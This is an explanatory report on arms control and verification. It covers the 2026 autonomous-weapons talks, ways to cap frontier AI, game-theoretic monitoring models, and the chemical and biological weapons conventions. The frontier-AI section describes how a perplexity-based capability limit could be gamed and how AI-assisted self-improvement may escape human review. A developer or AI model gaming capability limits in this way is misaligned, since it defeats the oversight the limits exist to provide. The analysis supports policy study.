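The objectors had several reasons. The American working paper, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, argued that a non-binding document is easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that states can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In 2023 American officials had worried that a treaty would deprive complying countries of useful and even life-saving applications, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

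Other objections appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparatory talks in September. Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and wanted each state to decide how its forces exercise human control. India asked for more time, noted that states face different security situations, and warned against impeding legitimate research or stigmatising a technology that is still developing. South Korea and Japan stressed that the major powers had to take part, but did not reject a treaty there. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a country that joined without its rivals would restrict its own forces but not theirs.

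The American point about revision is stronger for autonomy than it was for lasers. Blindness is the same whichever laser causes it, but a detailed rule about software could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. The point is weaker against the ICRC's lines, which refer to the target and would not change with the software. Austria responded to the calls for more discussion by saying that another round would not settle the remaining disagreements.

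The text weakened in stages during the closed meetings. According to Løvold, who supported a treaty, the proposed "protocol" became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and later one with "binding and non-binding elements". The words Russia objected to, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", stayed in the draft until the early hours of Saturday, 21 November.

Under the adopted mandate, the experts are to write, by consensus, a document on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement it. They are also to consider whether the law needs developing, and to recommend in 2028 whether the result should be a binding protocol. They first meet on 1 March 2027.

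People at the conference disagreed about how much this was worth. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The new mandate is for a document, while the previous one was only for the elements of a possible document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the outcome as a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold regards the outcome as empty because Russia and the United States can still veto a binding rule, and thinks supporters should now pursue one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions.

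Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than losing "negotiate", which got most of the attention. Even a non-binding document could help if each army could learn from it exactly what the others would not do. Armies would have nothing new to recognise in a binding protocol that only repeated the general duty to spare civilians.

### What to limit in frontier AI

States could base a rule for frontier models on the compute used in training, on what the finished model can do, or on particular uses.

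A limit on training compute is the easiest to state. Developers estimate the number of calculations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union's AI Act already uses a line of this kind, at 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, so nobody needs to cross the line by accident.

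But nothing special happens at any particular amount of compute, so a developer just below the limit can always argue for a little more. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or by another model to write the training data. And a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs only an eighth as much after two years. States that wanted to keep the same abilities out of reach would have to keep agreeing on lower limits.

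A limit on measured capability addresses the danger more directly. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

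Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that did come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. Lower is better. Perplexity is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and tends to fall steadily as models become more capable.

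However, perplexity does not directly show how a model compares with people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of that time beat people at next-token prediction, although they were much worse than people at most other tasks. Companies would need other tests to decide what perplexity corresponds to a model being dangerously more capable than people.

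Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit by leaving text similar to the test passages out of the training data, so that its model predicts them badly. It could also stop pretraining early and use the compute for reinforcement learning, which makes a model better at completing tasks without necessarily making it better at predicting text.

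A limit based on tests of specific abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, would be closer to what governments fear. But a developer learns the result only after training the model, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to draw out the ability. A company that meant to comply could cross the limit without knowing it, as bomber crews did when they missed their targets.

Rules about particular uses of AI can be as simple as "no gas". The clearest is that only a human may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Rules about developing AI become unclear more easily. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period shows that its models already help to build their successors. As models do more of this work,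 a researcher may approve more changes than anyone could read, and there will be no clear day when AI began to improve itself.

The closest equivalent to "no gas" for training frontier models would be a complete stop to new large training runs. Its supporters would still have to define "large", but they could set the limit so far below what leading developers use that any frontier project would clearly exceed it. Such a limit would be easy to recognise and hard to cross gradually. A complete stop would also demand the most of states, because they would give up every later model, including those that might have been safe.

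## Why monitoring decides whether an agreement is possible

A gas attack will be noticed, but a rival can build a weapon without anyone finding out, however clearly an agreement forbids it. Limits on making or holding weapons therefore depend on verification.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider fear of cheating only part of the reason such limits are rare, though people often give it as the explanation. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output, and rivals could reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. If fear of cheating were the only obstacle, a state could remove it by letting inspectors in. But monitoring that is close enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected state, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

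### The model in words

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states have a dispute, and one of them could secretly arm. In each period the other state, the monitor, either offers its rival a settlement or acts against it, which could mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the rival accepts the settlement, it decides in secret whether to spend money on arming. An attempt may fail, in which case the state can try again in the next period. If an attempt succeeds, everyone finds out, and the newly armed state can demand better terms.

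Without a deal, the rival arms to strengthen its bargaining position. The monitor either tolerates this or responds, and both outcomes waste resources that an agreement would save. Under a deal, the rival refrains from arming in return for a more generous settlement. If the monitor catches it cheating, the concessions stop and both states return to acting as they would without a deal.

The monitor in this model may miss an attempt to arm, but it never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think occasional false alarms would not change their main results but would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

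### When a deal needs no inspectors

Sometimes the monitor can see enough with its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages, which diplomats call national technical means. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
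- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together gain from the deal compared with having none.
- k is what one period of arming costs.
- W is what the cheating state can expect once it is newly armed.
- V is what it can expect if the monitor catches and punishes it.

The right-hand side, the temptation to cheat, is the expected gain from arming, which arrives one period later, minus the cost. The left-hand side is what the cheating state can expect to lose. The monitor can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, because if it offered more it would do better without the deal. The cheating state loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because success is public, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it.

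To illustrate the condition with made-up numbers, let δ be 0.9, S be 1, k be 0.1 and W − V be 4. The disputed issues are worth 1 per period, so with a discount factor δ of 0.9 they are worth 10 in total.

If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period (λ = 0.1), the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.26. The expected loss is 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal works if the loss is at least as large as the temptation, so the monitor must detect at least about 21 per cent of attempts (τ ≥ 0.17/0.81).

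If the chance of success is 20 per cent (λ = 0.2), the temptation rises to 0.62 and the expected loss becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ. The monitor now has to detect about 61 per cent of attempts.

Doubling the speed of secret arming has therefore almost tripled the detection rate the deal requires. A state that cheats usually needs several attempts, and each gives the monitor another chance to notice. If λ is 0.1, a monitor that detects 21 per cent of attempts has about a two-in-three chance of catching a persistent cheat before it succeeds, but that chance falls below half if λ is 0.2.

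An agreement also needs less monitoring when there is less to gain from cheating. If λ stays at 0.2 but W − V falls from 4 to 2, detecting 11 per cent of attempts is enough. A treaty that allowed each side a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than one that allowed none, because one hidden bomb matters much less when the other side has a hundred.

For simplicity, the example changes only λ, but the other values can also change in the full model. The proofs in Coe and Vaynman's appendix show that a state able to arm quickly may also do better without a deal, which changes both S and V.

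### When inspectors see too much

Inspections can detect what a state's own intelligence misses. If inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible in the model, even for a weapon that a state could build quickly and that would give it a decisive advantage. With perfect inspection, a state would know at once if its rival began to arm and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race until the rival began to arm.

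An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. If a state opens up enough, the monitoring state could gain more by using such knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping to the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses to open up that far.

Monitoring must therefore be strong enough to deter cheating without exposing too much. Suppose, in the example above, that any inspection able to detect more than half of all attempts to cheat would reveal too much. The two states could make a deal when λ is 0.1, because detecting 21 per cent of attempts is enough. They could not make one when λ is 0.2, because every level of inspection would be either too weak for the monitor or too revealing for its rival. Coe and Vaynman also worked out a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other, and the deal again fails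 if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

How much monitoring a state will accept depends partly on what else inspectors would find at the sites they visit. A ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons requires access to a few large plants, many of them civilian. A ban on assembling the weapons would require access to many military bases, because assembly takes little space and the tests resemble ordinary work with explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this logic by providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have rejected any deal that gave inspectors easy access to those bases, since the United States could have used the inspectors' findings to choose targets.

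### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq could have rearmed quickly, because it had owned chemical and biological weapons, had come close to building a nuclear one, and still had the experts. American intelligence could not have monitored Iraq's compliance alone. Before the war it had not discovered how far the nuclear programme had advanced, and most of the biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

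Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

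Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Koblentz found a good deal of evidence against an older explanation for the obstruction, that Saddam wanted Iran to think Iraq still had such weapons, and no evidence for it.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is less certain, because it assumes that the United States mainly wanted to disarm Iraq. If the United States wanted Saddam gone anyway, even full inspections might not have led to a deal.

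### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The same governments negotiated over all three, so the weapons themselves probably explain part of the difference.

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections, and the powers saw no need for any. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. A French delegate said it was difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Spies could miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but the British Admiralty was confident it would notice any large excess.

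Armies and air forces could grow much faster. A country with conscription had a reserve of trained men, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. To monitor limits on them, countries would have needed inspectors. The Allies had sent inspectors to Germany after the First World War. Britain and France both thought the system had worked, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse it.

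Britain could refuse inspections, and it did. Its stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and the Admiralty relied on other countries not knowing this. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and a minister warned that inspections would show France that the promise was worthless. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. France would not accept limits on armies or aircraft without inspections, so the powers agreed on no such limits.

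The powers could have gotten around the problem by banning all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, because spies could easily have spotted violations. Coe and Vaynman mention this option to show how damaging it would have been, since it would have deprived every economy of cars and lorries.

Coe and Vaynman found little support in the conference transcripts or in British and American internal discussions for another possible explanation, that the powers limited warships because they considered them offensive weapons. Negotiators tried to define offensive weapons, but each state tended to describe the arms it relied on as defensive.

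The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, until Germany and Japan abandoned them. Meanwhile, navies built heavy cruisers up to the permitted size, and competition in other weapons continued.

### The Cold War

A 1951 CIA study noted that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also put more American secrets at risk. For decades the United States usually demanded inspections and the Soviet Union usually refused them. Some American proposals were insincere. The United States would not have accepted such inspections on its own territory, but it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

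In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of bombers, long-range missiles and missile defences, with extensive inspections, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, which limited missile launchers and needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Each side could count launchers by satellite, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. However, the Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have locked in the American lead.

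Satellites could not do the same for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Crews could move these missiles at night on mobile launchers. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but as a treaty became likely, American officials began to worry about giving Soviet inspectors the same right. They called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have asked to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

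The solution was to limit what inspectors could see. One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured only the second stage, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without opening its container. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

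The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about the danger of inspections, concluding that the generals opposed them mainly to hide incompetence and disorder. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", but the politicians outvoted him.

The INF Treaty is good evidence that careful design can ease the trade-off, but it also shows why the theory is hard to test. If the severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of opinion, researchers can easily judge it mild whenever talks succeeded and severe whenever they failed. Coe and Vaynman reduce this risk by citing what American and British officials wrote during the negotiations. Much of their Soviet evidence, however, comes from memoirs by people who knew how the talks had ended.

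A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Each side would have to trust that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. That trust is harder to win after Iraq.

### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman's model does not predict which weapons will be too hard to monitor. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, including the weapons that states have managed to limit, so the common answer that the hard ones are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, does not distinguish them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) therefore divides dual use into two dimensions.

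Distinguishability is how easily others can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on how the military version looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert the civilian version. A battleship's armour and heavy guns set it apart from a cargo ship, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, monitors need more access.

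Integration is how widely a technology is used across a military and an economy. Technologies that are cheap to make and run tend to spread widely. When integration is high, inspectors who check one thing learn about many others. For example, inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones could also learn trade secrets and how many drones the country could build in a war. A nuclear plant is separate from most of a country's forces, so inspectors there learn little about its tanks or aircraft.

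In terms of the earlier model, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of monitoring, and high integration lowers the maximum. When both occur, the minimum may exceed the maximum. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

They tested the scheme on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

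| Type of technology | What fell there | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range rockets from 1970; space technology until 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology; biotechnology until 1953; rockets until 1970; firearms until 1840; hypersonic vehicles | 3 of 6 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships, submarines, torpedoes, aeroplanes, helicopters, airships, armoured vehicles, artillery, machine guns, firearms from 1840, explosives, cruise missiles, air defences, lasers, railcars, drones until 2006 | 16 of 16 |
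| Hard to distinguish, many uses (dead zone) | Cyber weapons; drones from 2006; biotechnology from 1953; space technology from 1970; motor vehicles | 1 of 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. None contradicts it.

Distinguishability appears to matter more than integration. All 18 episodes with an easily distinguished technology led to some agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 where the technology was hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe had expected only modest prospects for agreement on technologies that are easy to distinguish but widely used. In those cases, states managed the risk by relying on their own intelligence or restricting the inspectors. Under the Korean armistice, for instance, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

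Three of these 16 agreements, on airships, railcars and torpedoes, were terms that victors dictated to defeated countries. Even dictated terms could be hard to enforce when a technology had both military and commercial uses. After the First World War, many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both kinds of goods, and the firm Rheinmetall disguised its artillery production as railway work.

Nuclear technology shows that states can accept close inspection of a technology that has few uses, even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. In 1967 West Germany worried that inspectors would steal its civilian nuclear secrets, but it saw no wider threat to its forces from inspection. It also wanted the Soviet Union to be able to confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, since that gave Moscow less reason to attack.

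### The dead zone

Cyber weapons are in the dead zone because security firms test their clients' networks with much the same tools that attackers use to break in, and because those tools work against systems throughout an economy. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996. Russia later proposed disarmament treaties for cyberspace at the United Nations, and the United States consistently opposed them.

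Drones entered the dead zone in 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. Until then, nearly all advanced drones had been military. Civilian and military models then grew more alike, and a country could convert one to the other with small changes.

Biotechnology is the only technology in the group with an agreement. States banned biological weapons in 1972 but included no means of inspection, and the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale.

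Motor vehicles are weaker evidence. A pickup truck with a machine gun in the back is hard to distinguish from other pickup trucks, but states never tried to limit such vehicles, so we can learn little about monitoring from the lack of an agreement.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about how states use a weapon instead of rules about what they own. Other states can see the effects of an attack without inspections, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

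### Rockets and satellites that changed places

Technologies that moved from one group to another are the best test, because the governments involved often stayed the same. Rockets, for example, became easier to limit. In 1962 American intelligence could already locate the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. By the early 1970s the military kept its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States then stopped demanding inspections.

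Another account, which Vaynman also worked on, credits better satellites for SALT I. The two are compatible, since the United States had to both see the silos and know what they were for. The end of the large American lead in missiles probably also helped. Because all three changes happened within a few years, nobody can say how much each contributed.

Space technology, by contrast, became harder to control. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what each was for. In 1967 states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The ban had no provision for inspections because American officials thought their own intelligence would be enough to check compliance. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Armies and businesses meanwhile came to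 depend on satellites for navigation, communication and much else.

The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it. They also suspected that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a complete ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections close enough to help could expose sensitive American military and civilian technology.

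Bad relations alone cannot explain why the superpowers could agree about missiles but not about satellites. Some historians blame the failure of the satellite talks on the worsening of relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the first talks had stalled before the invasion. In June of that year, the two governments had also signed a second treaty on long-range missiles. The last round of satellite talks failed in the same period that produced the INF Treaty.

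### What the data leave out

Vaynman and Volpe coded each technology by judgement. Under their instructions, the coder weighs several attributes and chooses "high" or "low" with no numerical threshold, so borderline cases can go either way. They gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, with few military uses, many civilian ones and low distinguishability, but placed only biotechnology in the dead zone. They did so partly because the biotechnology industry opposed inspections, while the chemical industry came to accept them. The distinction is reasonable, but they drew it knowing how the negotiations had turned out.

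The data also record whether states reached an agreement, not whether the agreement restrained them. Submarines count as a success even though the rules protecting merchant crews collapsed in both world wars. So do modern firearms, even though armed groups obtain them easily.

The study deliberately covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, which is its most important limitation for AI. It excludes components such as microprocessors, technologies that improve other weapons, support systems such as communications, and the means of production. In a quick coding of some excluded examples, Vaynman and Volpe rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. They left these out of the main count because states had not seriously considered limiting them by agreement and had little to gain from doing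 so. The 29 episodes therefore include no attempt to control a general-purpose technology like AI, so Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that military AI will fall in the dead zone rests only on their theory.

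## Inspection in practice: chemical and biological weapons

States have banned both chemical and biological weapons, and most people find both disgusting. Both are easy to hide in civilian industry, because plants that make medicines, pesticides and plastics could also make weapons. But the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none, so the two bans allow an unusually close comparison of agreements with and without inspection.

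### What the chemical ban covers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. The negotiators chose this definition because a list of forbidden chemicals would have missed agents not yet invented and would have banned chemicals that industry needs. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical someone intends to use as a weapon counts, whether or not the convention lists it. The quantity also has to fit the purpose. A waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but an army breaks the ban if it packs chlorine into bombs.

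Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, that inspectors use to decide where to look. The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

| Group | Examples | Civilian use | Plants must declare production above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | 100 grams a year in most cases |
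| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | Limited | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large | 30 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Large | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Governments collect these declarations from companies and send them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors then visit some of the plants, with two days' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' notice for plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. The inspectors compare each plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

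The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015) and carried out 200 in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Members had declared more than 5,300 industrial sites by about 2013, so at 200 visits a year the average site would wait about 27 years for one. Inspectors go more often to plants with riskier chemicals, which leaves even fewer visits for the rest. They also seldom take samples. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions six sampling missions among the year's 200 inspections.

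### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only declared plants, but any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. Inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice and the accused state cannot refuse them, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The accused state can keep the inspectors outside the disputed site for up to four and a half days, but they can watch what leaves in the meantime.

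No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so might have to reveal how it learned of the suspected weapons, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. Member states have preferred milder steps. In 2025, for example, Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan to respond to allegations that it had used chemical weapons.

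The OPCW cannot open an investigation unless a member asks for one. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating. But each year without one makes the first request a bigger diplomatic step, so a government with something to hide has less reason to expect it.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Chemical companies had good reason to fear inspections, since a visitor who understands chemistry can learn a lot from a plant's temperatures, catalysts and yields. They also had a reputation to protect, because Iraq had made its poison gas in the 1980s with ingredients and equipment from Western suppliers.

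Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators for years. In September 1989, company representatives met officials from dozens of governments in Canberra and backed a ban on chemical weapons. Several governments ran trial inspections at working plants to find out what confidential information would leak.

The resulting rules limit what inspectors can learn. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state can cover equipment, switch off computers and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. The instruments used to analyse samples can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. Inspectors can then learn whether a nerve agent ingredient is present without learning the recipe for the company's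 own product. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile plant solved a similar problem. A commission settles disputes over leaked information. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), an OPCW official's speech to that commission, describes the confidentiality policy as essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

Companies also had a commercial motive. Starting in 2000, the convention would bar members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. During the US Senate's ratification debate in 1997, the main American industry association lobbied for the treaty and warned that staying out could cost its member companies as much as $600 million a year in sales.

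### The destruction of declared stocks

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. The convention gave members ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension of five, and both countries missed the last deadline, in 2012. Üzümcü (2024), who headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls "lengthy and sometimes fierce debates" before members let the work continue in return for more transparency.

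Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American rocket filled with sarin, which was also the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. Inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles.

Older weapons are still turning up. By October 2025, teams in China had recovered more than 170,000 chemical munitions and other items that Japanese forces abandoned there, and had destroyed about 134,000. Four countries remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

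### Hidden weapons in Syria

Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and within about a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything on the list. Inspectors then repeatedly reported that the list was incomplete. They could not find the missing weapons because the government suspected of hiding them controlled where inspectors could go. In 2018 the OPCW set up a team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks, but Syria did not let the team in until February 2025, two months after President Bashar al-Assad fell.

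Syria's new government has cooperated with inspectors. In May 2026 they reached several undeclared sites and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta in 2013 (UN Geneva, 2026). In July OPCW members restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

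The inspectors had therefore been right for more than ten years that Syria was lying. Verification succeeded in the narrow sense, but other governments could not agree on how to respond, and Assad's forces went on using gas.

The search for what remains depends on money. Late payments by members forced the OPCW to use up its cash reserve in October 2025. Koblentz reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

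### Assassinations and tear gas

In February 2017 attackers at Kuala Lumpur airport killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by wiping the nerve agent VX on his face. In March 2018 someone put Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died months later after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement. The OPCW had confirmed six months before the Salisbury attack that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons.

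Routine inspections could hardly have prevented these attacks, because inspectors look for production by the tonne and an assassin needs less than a gram. Members did not add Novichok agents to the schedules until 2019, although the ban on toxic chemicals intended as weapons had always covered them.

OPCW-designated laboratories have identified CS, a tear gas that the convention bans in warfare, in grenades and soil from the front line in Ukraine. The organisation published three reports on such samples between November 2024 and June 2025. Ukrainian investigators collected the samples, and Ukraine asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical, so the reports do not establish who used it. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but Russia denies it.

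Inspectors can do little to prevent such use, because members do not have to open their tear gas stocks to regular inspection. The director-general warned in 2025 that the OPCW therefore cannot verify that members keep these chemicals for police work.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose. Members may keep only the types and amounts of germs and toxins that they can justify for peaceful uses, such as making vaccines.

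When Britain proposed the ban in 1968, it thought verification was technically impossible. The Soviet Union opposed inspections anyway. The United States had little reason to insist on them, since President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

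Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of gas, which take a large plant to make and a depot to store. Germs multiply, so a state can keep a few vials, grow a large quantity within weeks in the same tanks that make vaccines, and sterilise the tanks afterwards. Germs are the older weapon most like an AI model that anyone can copy. The likeness is limited, though, because turning a culture into a weapon that could strike an army or a city takes skill in drying, milling and spraying, and much of that work requires special equipment.

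### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme produced anthrax and smallpox as weapons and, by some estimates, employed up to 60,000 people.

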